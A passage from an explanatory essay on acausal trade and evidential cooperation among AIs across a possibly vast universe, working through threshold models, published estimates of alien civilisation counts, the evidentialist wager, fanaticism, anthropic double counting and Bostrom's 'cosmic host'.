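Real cases probably fall between these two. A ton of steel can serve only one goal, but many AIs may share that goal, and all of them benefit if they care about what happens everywhere. Sharing a goal also has a drawback, which Treutlein's model includes. When AIs with my values cooperate, they spend resources on other goals instead of mine.

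Treutlein sorts agents into types, each with its own values and circumstances. An agent of type t has an expected utility of

u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t)

Here u(t′, t) is what an agent of type t′ contributes to the values of type t, p(t′ | t) is the probability an agent of type t assigns to a given other agent being of type t′, and the sum runs over all types. When n is large, the first term hardly matters. Because n − 1 multiplies both the gains from agents with other values and the losses from agents with the same values, whether a compromise is worthwhile then depends on how common each type is, not on n.

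We can add this to the threshold model. Let s be the share of the other agents who have my values, and let t now stand for the share whose values differ and whose cooperation is worth b to me. I should cooperate when

ρ(N − 1)(tb − sc) > c

The table uses the same values as before, with ρ at 0.01 and b at half of c, and assumes that everyone without my values belongs to the second group.

| Share of the others with my values | Smallest N at which cooperating pays |
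|---|---|
| 0 | 202 |
| 10% | 287 |
| 30% | 2,002 |
| One third or more | no number is enough |

If most AIs want the same things, they have little to trade, however many there are. If their values differ enough, the number of AIs affects the decision whether to trade until it is well past the threshold at which trade becomes worthwhile. Beyond that, an increase from a million to a trillion doesn't change the decision.

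This form of the condition also helps if the universe is infinite, because the shares may still be well defined when N is infinite. Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents. He thinks it's plausible that infinite ethics will leave his conclusions unchanged, but he worries more that a continuous range of agents and values could create new problems.

### How similar the reasoning is

An AI's decision is evidence only about agents that decide for similar reasons. If it cooperates because it accepts the argument for ECL, its decision is no evidence about agents that have never considered that argument. Oesterheld suggests that the decisions of two AIs explicitly based on the same decision theory may be better evidence about each other than the decisions of two humans are.

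The evidence from humans is mixed. When Hofstadter tried a similar game on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 chose the selfish option. Some of the six who cooperated gave unrelated reasons, such as not wanting to appear in print as a defector. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment, 84% of players chose selfishly when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 97% did when they knew the other had been selfish. Only 63% did when they didn't know the other's choice. We would expect this pattern if some people treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's, but the standard explanation is that they were irrational.

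Oesterheld argues that agents could reason as we do while wanting different things, because decision theories are compatible with almost any values. This responds to the possible objection that only near-copies of ourselves resemble us closely enough for our choices to be evidence about theirs, and that near-copies share our values, which leaves nothing to trade. The argument shows that suitable trading partners are possible, but not that they are common.

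Some agents might also tend to do the opposite of what we do, but the effect of this is limited, because two agents that both do the opposite of a third do the same thing as each other. Oesterheld measures the connection between two agents by their covariance, which is positive if they tend to make the same choice and negative if they tend to make opposite ones. For an average agent among n, the covariances with all the others can add up to as much as (n − 1)/4 but never to less than −1/4. In a large population, positive connections can therefore have a much larger combined effect than negative ones.

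### Values and resources

An AI can gain from ECL only if it cares about the state of the world, including distant parts of it, and if others can work out what it wants and provide it. Oesterheld gives the example of an imaginary species that cares only about its own members and could not exist under our laws of physics, so nothing we do could benefit it.

Gains from trade are often largest when an AI's goals have diminishing returns. In an example that Treutlein adapts from Stuart Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit that either person spends on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her. Each person who spends x units on Bob's goals adds √(2x) for him, so that person's first units help most. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. If Alice spends 1 unit on Bob's goals and he spends 2 on hers, she gets 11 and he gets about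 3.9.

These gains can shrink quickly if each side thinks the other's values are rare. One version of Treutlein's model has two sets of values, and each gains in proportion to the square root of the resources spent on it. Working through this case gives gains of 41% if each side expects half of the other agents to hold the other set of values, 5% if it expects a quarter, and 0.6% if it expects a tenth. Armstrong called this a "double decrease", because each side expects fewer partners and is also willing to give less to each. The gains fall more slowly if returns diminish faster, following a logarithm instead of a square root.

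The number of AIs also matters less than the resources they control, at least for anything that takes matter or energy. A trillion quiet AIs with one star each would together have about as many stars as three galaxies like ours. A single expanding civilisation might hold a million galaxies. An estimate of a few thousand expanding civilisations could therefore imply far more trade than an estimate of a trillion quiet AIs.

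If expanding civilisations eventually fill all of space, their number again doesn't affect the total they could provide. With twice as many civilisations, each would hold half as much territory and so could provide about half as much.

### The cost of working out what others want

Detailed prediction takes a lot of compute, and an AI can't obtain the source code of a partner it will never observe. It would have to work out which kinds of species evolve, which AIs they build and how those AIs reason, then simulate typical examples. This is worthwhile only if the AI gains more from the trade than it would from using the compute for something else. An AI with enough compute to simulate only a thousand kinds of partner would gain little if a million kinds existed, but it would gain if the thousand most common kinds became more numerous.

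ECL needs less detail, but cooperators still have to know roughly what others value. Oesterheld points out that the precision required depends on how values are distributed. If values are spread fairly evenly, an AI that guesses slightly wrong will still benefit someone, though not the agents it meant to benefit, but if values form small, widely separated clusters, the same error may benefit nobody.

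The cooperators also need to choose the same compromise. Treutlein shows that they must all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values to obtain all the possible gains. Since they can't negotiate the weights, they need a rule that stands out as natural. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Even then, some groups may do better by leaving the compromise and cooperating only among themselves. With more kinds of AI, there are more values to weigh and more groups that might leave.

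### When AIs can also meet

If AIs are common enough, some of them will come into physical contact and can bargain in the ordinary way. They can inspect each other, repay help and punish cheating. Oesterheld thinks this kind of direct interaction is one reason acausal reasoning matters so little between people on Earth. We usually deal with each other repeatedly, so a strategy like tit for tat, in which each player copies the other's last move, can sustain cooperation. One person's choice is also only weak evidence about what each other person will choose, and there are too few of us for that evidence to add up to much.

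Contact can also weaken acausal trade between neighbours. Once two AIs can watch each other, each AI's own choice is weaker evidence of what the other will do, and unless they are updateless, they lose that reason to cooperate.

Contact could take a long time even in a fairly crowded universe. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's scenario with about 7,000 expanding civilisations per observable universe, light from one of them is certain to reach Earth within about four billion years, but the chance of this happening in the next century is about one in 20 million.

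Most AIs may never be able to meet ours. Ord's limit for any possible meeting is 79.4 billion light years, a radius that encloses about five times the volume of the observable universe. If all of space is 800 times as large as the observable part and AIs are spread evenly, more than 99% of them are beyond that limit, however common they are.

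## Deciding about acausal trade when the number is unknown

An AI that will never observe most of its possible partners has to decide whether to cooperate without knowing how many there are. In the threshold model, suppose that cooperating makes each other agent one percentage point more likely to cooperate, and that the AI gains half as much from each agent that cooperates as it loses by cooperating itself. The AI then expects a net gain from cooperating if there are more than 200 other agents. Published distributions give widely different probabilities that there are.

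### The threshold applied to published estimates

The table gives the chance that the expected number of other agents is above 200, for different sizes of the whole universe. The figures are calculated approximately from the published inputs and count each independent origin as one agent. The rows for Sandberg and colleagues include an AI factor between 0.0001 and 1. Lacki's row counts intelligent species, and Finnveden's rows count only expanding civilisations.

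| Distribution | Observable universe only | 800 times as large | 10¹³ times | 10⁷⁸ times | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and colleagues, before the Fermi observation | 62% | 64% | 72% | 97% | 100% |
| Sandberg and colleagues, given no settlers | 15% | 20% | 36% | 93% | 100% |
| Lacki | 17% | 18% | 19% | 24% | 100% |
| Finnveden, without SIA | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3% | 41% | 100% |
| Finnveden, with SIA | 92% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 100% |

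The lowest and highest figures for the observable universe come from the same model, with and without SIA. The exact threshold for the number of other species matters much less, since in Lacki's distribution the chance of at least one is 18% and the chance of more than 200 is 17%.

A universe 800 times the observable volume, the minimum from the Planck data and galaxy surveys, barely changes the answer. Even a factor of 10⁷⁸ has little effect on Lacki's row, because that prior allows intelligence to be rarer than one in 10 to the power of a billion. An infinite universe has more than 200 AIs on any estimate that puts their density above zero. Giving equal odds to an infinite universe and one 800 times the observable volume would raise the 15% in the second row to 60%.

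### The wager on populous worlds

An agent can't decide from the chance of passing the threshold alone, because cooperating could return slightly more than it costs or billions of times more. If each cooperator's act benefits everyone, an agent that maximises expected value should compare the mean number of other agents with the threshold. A small chance of a very large number can account for most of that mean. In the invented example below, ρ (the increase in each other agent's chance of cooperating) is 0.01, and b (the value of each act) is half the cost c.

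| Number of other AIs | Probability | Return from cooperating | Contribution to the average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 39% | 5c | about 2c |
| A trillion | 1% | 5 billion c | 50 million c |

The agent will probably get nothing back, but its average return is 50 million times what it gives up. If the probability of a trillion AIs were only one in a billion, that case would still contribute 5c, more than twice as much as the middle row. An agent that reasons this way acts as if it lives in a populous universe, even if it believes it probably doesn't.

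The wager fails if each cooperator has a fixed benefit to divide among the others, because the number of agents then cancels out.

### Wagering on a decision theory

All of this assumes evidential reasoning. On causal decision theory, helping a distant AI means giving up c and causing nothing good in return, so the number of distant AIs is irrelevant. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that an altruist should usually follow evidential decision theory even if they consider causal decision theory much more likely to be correct, because more is at stake if evidential decision theory is correct.

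In one thought experiment, you can take one or both of two boxes. The first contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The second contains ten doses if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and is empty if the predictor expected you to take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, which saves one more life whatever the predictor did. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, evidential decision theory recommends taking only the second box, which saves 8.8 more lives on average.

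Suppose you give evidential decision theory a probability of 1% and causal decision theory 99%. The evidential theory favors taking one box by 8.8 lives, which counts as 0.088 after weighting by probability. The causal theory favors taking both boxes by one life, which counts as 0.99, so you should take both. Now suppose many other agents face the same choice, and your taking one box is evidence that raises the probability of each doing the same by one percentage point. Each agent then adds 0.088 lives (1% of 8.8) to the evidential stakes before weighting, and nothing to the causal stakes. With 1,025 of them, the evidential stakes reach 99 lives, which count as 0.99 after weighting, the same as the causal theory's one life.

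The same hedging raises the threshold for trade. If q is the probability you give to evidential decision theory, you need more than 200/q other agents instead of 200. That is 1,000 if q is 20%, and 20,000 if q is 1%. Raising the threshold from 200 to 20,000 hardly affects the wide distributions. In Sandberg and colleagues' estimates, the chance that the observable universe has enough agents falls from 62% to 61% before the Fermi observation, and from 15% to about 12% given no settlers. In Finnveden's model with SIA, it falls from 92% to about 0.02%, because the absence of settlers limits how many expanding civilisations there can be. Quiet AIs could still bring the total above 20,000, since the same model has a median of at least 1.5 million technological species.

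MacAskill's team uses two examples to support hedging between decision theories. If the first box held only a stick of gum and the second might hold a million doses, most people would feel they should leave the gum. If a book from the year 10,000 proved which decision theory was correct, it would seem reckless not to pay $5 to read it before choosing. Yet someone certain of any one theory would consider the $5 wasted, because they would already know which boxes to take.

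A critic can reply that you should follow the correct decision theory, or the one you find most probable, rather than hedge. MacAskill and colleagues accept that this is an open question. They also acknowledge a regress, since anyone unsure about decision theories should presumably also be unsure about the rule for weighing them, and about the rule for choosing that rule. They therefore conclude only that if you ought to hedge, you should generally do what evidential decision theory recommends.

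Their argument does not require aliens, because the correlated agents could be future humans. According to an estimate they cite, Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. The number of independent AI origins matters for trade between parties of different origins, who are less likely to reason alike but more likely to want different things.

### Cook's wager on trade

Someone who uses ADT and values average good should act mostly as if we are alone, giving that possibility a weight of 89% under Cook's balanced prior, because Earth's descendants have more influence on the average if nobody else contributes to it. The Center on Long-Term Risk study finds that trade could reverse this.

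In its model, a civilisation can spend resources on another's goals and get back x times as much value as it would have produced alone. It accepts trades with x above 1 and refuses the rest. The distribution of x depends on a parameter k:

chance that a trade returns more than x = e⁻ᵏˣ

| k | Trades worth making | Trades that return more than double | Average return on trades worth making |
|---|---|---|---|
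| 1 | 37% | 14% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% | 11 |

The last column follows from the formula, which makes the average return on accepted trades 1 + 1/k.

Trade gives Earth's descendants influence over other civilisations' resources as well as their own, so it makes our decisions more important in worlds where others exist. To outweigh the 89%, it would have to make those decisions about eight times as important (89/11). That might be possible if k is 0.1 but would be difficult if k is 1, and there is no evidence about which value is closer to the truth.

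Cook counts only partners within the affectable universe, though he notes that an agent using a non-causal decision theory might also gain from trade beyond it. If so, an agent alone in its affectable universe could still have trading partners.

Conflict has the opposite effect. Cook also models a future in which all the civilisations in our reach fight and one winner takes the whole region. The fighting wastes resources on average, so even someone who values total good should act as if we are alone if they think such a war is likely enough.

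### Tiny chances of enormous numbers

Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it lets a tiny probability of an enormous payoff override everything else. The wager on populous worlds can be fanatical. Suppose there is a one in a trillion chance that 10³⁰ other AIs exist, and otherwise none do. With the same ρ and b as before, the expected benefit of cooperating is 5 × 10¹⁵ times what the agent gives up. An agent that follows the rule would therefore accept an enormous sacrifice that would almost certainly achieve nothing.

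We could ignore probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in a million, but whether a possibility falls below it depends on how we describe the possibility. Suppose there is a 1% chance of "many AIs". If we split that into a million equally likely exact numbers of AIs, each has a probability of one in 100 million, and we would ignore them all.

A better response is to limit how much the total benefit can be worth. If it can't exceed 1,000c, a one in a trillion chance of reaching that limit adds only a billionth of c. Someone who values total good would reject this limit, because it makes an agent indifferent between universes with a large number of cooperators and universes with vastly more. But the limit seems reasonable for many human goals. Bostrom (2024) observes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that we would much rather have one galaxy for our goals with certainty than a 1% chance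 of 100 galaxies.

The objection is much weaker against cooperation that takes few resources, because most of the distributions above give 200 partners more than a remote chance. An agent can accept a 15% chance of a tenfold return, which is an ordinary bet, and still refuse to give up most of its resources for a one in a trillion chance.

### Counting the same agents twice

Combining SIA with evidential decision theory can count the same agents twice. SIA multiplies the probability of a hypothesis by the number of observers like us, and evidential decision theory then multiplies the stakes by the number of agents whose choices correlate with ours.

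In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails. If she is offered a coupon at each waking that pays £1 on tails, the fair price is 67p. Suppose she gives tails a probability of two thirds, as SIA does, and also counts both coupons she would buy on tails. At £x each, she compares an expected gain of 2/3 × 2(1 − x) with an expected loss of 1/3 × x, so she will pay up to 80p. At 75p, she would lose 75p on heads and gain 50p on tails, an average loss of 12.5p each time the experiment is run.

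If one hypothesis implies 10¹⁰ times as many civilisations like ours as another does, an altruist who counts them in both ways will mistakenly favour it by a factor of 10²⁰.

The solution is to count an agent's copies only once. Cook combines non-causal decision theories either with unadjusted probabilities or with SSA and the narrowest reference class, which rules out only worlds that contain nobody with our evidence. An altruist who uses the 92% from Finnveden's SIA row should not also add up the effects of all its copies' choices.

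### When the sums are infinite

If space is infinite, infinitely many agents face the two-box problem. They receive infinitely many doses whether they all take one box or all take both. Adding up the doses therefore gives no reason to prefer either choice.

MacAskill and colleagues consider a rule that compares what two actions achieve, on average, within larger and larger regions centred on the agent. If one action is better in every region beyond a certain size, it is better overall. Taking one box is better under this rule if agents who tend to choose as you do outnumber those who tend to choose the opposite in every sufficiently large region.

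A drawback of the rule is that moving the same people to different places can change which action it recommends, even if each person's welfare stays the same. But MacAskill's team note that without rules like this, many infinite worlds can't be compared, so they limit their claim about infinite worlds to people who want to be able to compare such worlds.

The rule also makes fanaticism worse. The evidential stakes grow without limit as the region expands, while the causal stakes stay the same, so any nonzero probability that evidential decision theory is right, even one in 10¹⁰⁰, is enough to decide the matter. The paper presents this as making its argument robust, but someone who distrusts tiny probabilities could equally see it as a reason to reject the rule.

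### Do alien AIs choose as we do?

No measurement supports the assumption that our cooperating makes each alien AI one percentage point more likely to cooperate. The true value of ρ could be zero, for example if alien AIs make decisions by methods that have nothing in common with ours.

Doubt about whether ρ is above zero raises the threshold in the same way as doubt about evidential decision theory. If there is a 90% chance that ρ is zero and a 10% chance that it is 0.01, its average is 0.001, and cooperating is worthwhile only if there are more than 2,000 others. Someone who also gives evidential decision theory a probability of 1% would need more than 200,000.

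A large enough universe can meet any such threshold if each act benefits everyone, but not if the benefit is divided. When it is divided, a tenfold fall in ρ requires a tenfold increase in the total benefit that each cooperator provides. Doubts about correlation therefore most weaken the case for trades in which each AI spends matter on one other AI's goals.

Some agents might tend to choose the opposite of what we choose. If they were exactly as common as agents who choose as we do, the effects would cancel, but MacAskill's team argue that this would be a striking coincidence. They think similar agents are more common, unless we have some reason to consider ourselves unusual. Oesterheld's limit on negative correlations supports them, because a typical agent in a large population can't have opposites everywhere.

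### Which decisions depend on the number

| Decision | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Whether to avoid something that nearly all AIs object to, wherever it happens | the number of AIs, until it is well past the threshold |
| Whether to spend matter on one distant AI's goals | ρ and the gain from each trade |
| How much weight to give each set of values in a compromise | how common each set is, and perhaps the resources behind it |
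| How many attempts to make at a task that needs doing only once | the number of AIs, even when it is large |
| Whether Earth's descendants should expand | the number of expanding civilisations within reach |

The last decision doesn't require acausal trade. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the introduction to a series of posts, considers what would follow if, without us, other civilisations would claim most of the available resources and use them about as well as we would. Preventing human extinction would then matter less for the long-term future, and ensuring that any civilisation we create has good values would matter relatively more. The post suggests giving early AI systems a preference against settling space, which people could remove once they could reliably correct those systems. If such an AI turned out to have bad values, it would leave space to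 other civilisations.

We can estimate the size of this effect from Finnveden's simulation, in which other civilisations would eventually take 64% of the space that Earth's descendants would have reached first. If those civilisations used the space as well as we would, our surviving to settle it would add only 36% as much value as if it would otherwise stay empty. If they used it half as well, the figure would be 68%. The similarity of civilisations is presented in the post as a hypothesis to investigate, and we have only one example of how a technological species behaves.

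A large total doesn't help with this decision. Infinitely many AIs beyond our reach would leave the nearby galaxies just as empty.

### Waiting for a better estimate

Suppose cooperating uses c units of resources and returns 10c if there are enough partners, but nothing if there aren't. If the chance of enough partners is 15%, cooperating now gains a net 0.5c on average. An agent that first learned whether there were enough partners, and cooperated only if there were, would gain a net 1.35c on average, so the information is worth 0.85c.

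If cooperating instead returned 5,000 times the resources it used, the information would still be worth only 0.85c. The agent would cooperate even without the information, so learning the number could only save the resources used when cooperation returns nothing. An estimate of the number is most valuable when the decision is close.

Delay has little physical downside. Cook calculates that if our descendants expand at half the speed of light, starting a century later would reduce the volume they could reach by about 0.000002%. He also finds a negligible chance that light from an expanding civilisation will first reach us within the next thousand years.

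But waiting can resolve only part of the uncertainty. Finding a second origin of life, or evidence about planets around red dwarfs, would improve estimates of how common civilisations are nearby. Neither would show whether space is infinite, which theory of observer selection is right, or whether causal decision theory is correct.

### Leaving the choice to successors

Bostrom thinks a "cosmic host", one or more powerful entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, probably exists. He considers it uncertain, and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains other civilisations, but he thinks an infinite or immensely large universe would contain advanced ones. He also allows for simulators and divine beings, so his conclusion covers much more than independent alien AIs.

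He suggests that such entities may have developed shared norms, partly by predicting one another's choices. We know very little about what those norms would require, so he recommends building AI that would be a "good cosmic citizen", cooperative and modest in its demands. This advice depends on the community existing, but it doesn't require an estimate of the community's size. It is also harder to test than any estimate in the table, because nobody has observed the host or its norms.

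Bostrom considers keeping resources in reserve until our successors know more, but identifies two problems. The successors might not want to cooperate, so we would still have to decide what kind of successors to create. And some reasons for cooperating might depend on ignorance. People who don't know whether they will be rich or poor have a selfish reason to support fair rules, which they can lose when they find out. Better-informed successors might likewise discover that they are unusually powerful and see no advantage in a compromise we would have accepted.

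Learning what the others will do would also remove an evidential agent's reason to cooperate, though not an updateless agent's. A civilisation that wants to leave the details of trade to its successors may therefore still need to choose their decision theory, or commit them to cooperating, before it learns what the others will do.

That choice could be difficult to reverse. Cook thinks an advanced AI's values, decision theory and commitments might become permanent, possibly long before anyone has a reliable estimate of how many partners exist. Bostrom adds that postponing advanced AI could mean it is never built. He tentatively concludes that the host would disfavour a delay that made this much more likely, but might welcome one that didn't if the time were spent making AI safe. That conclusion depends on a guess about the preferences of entities we have never observed.
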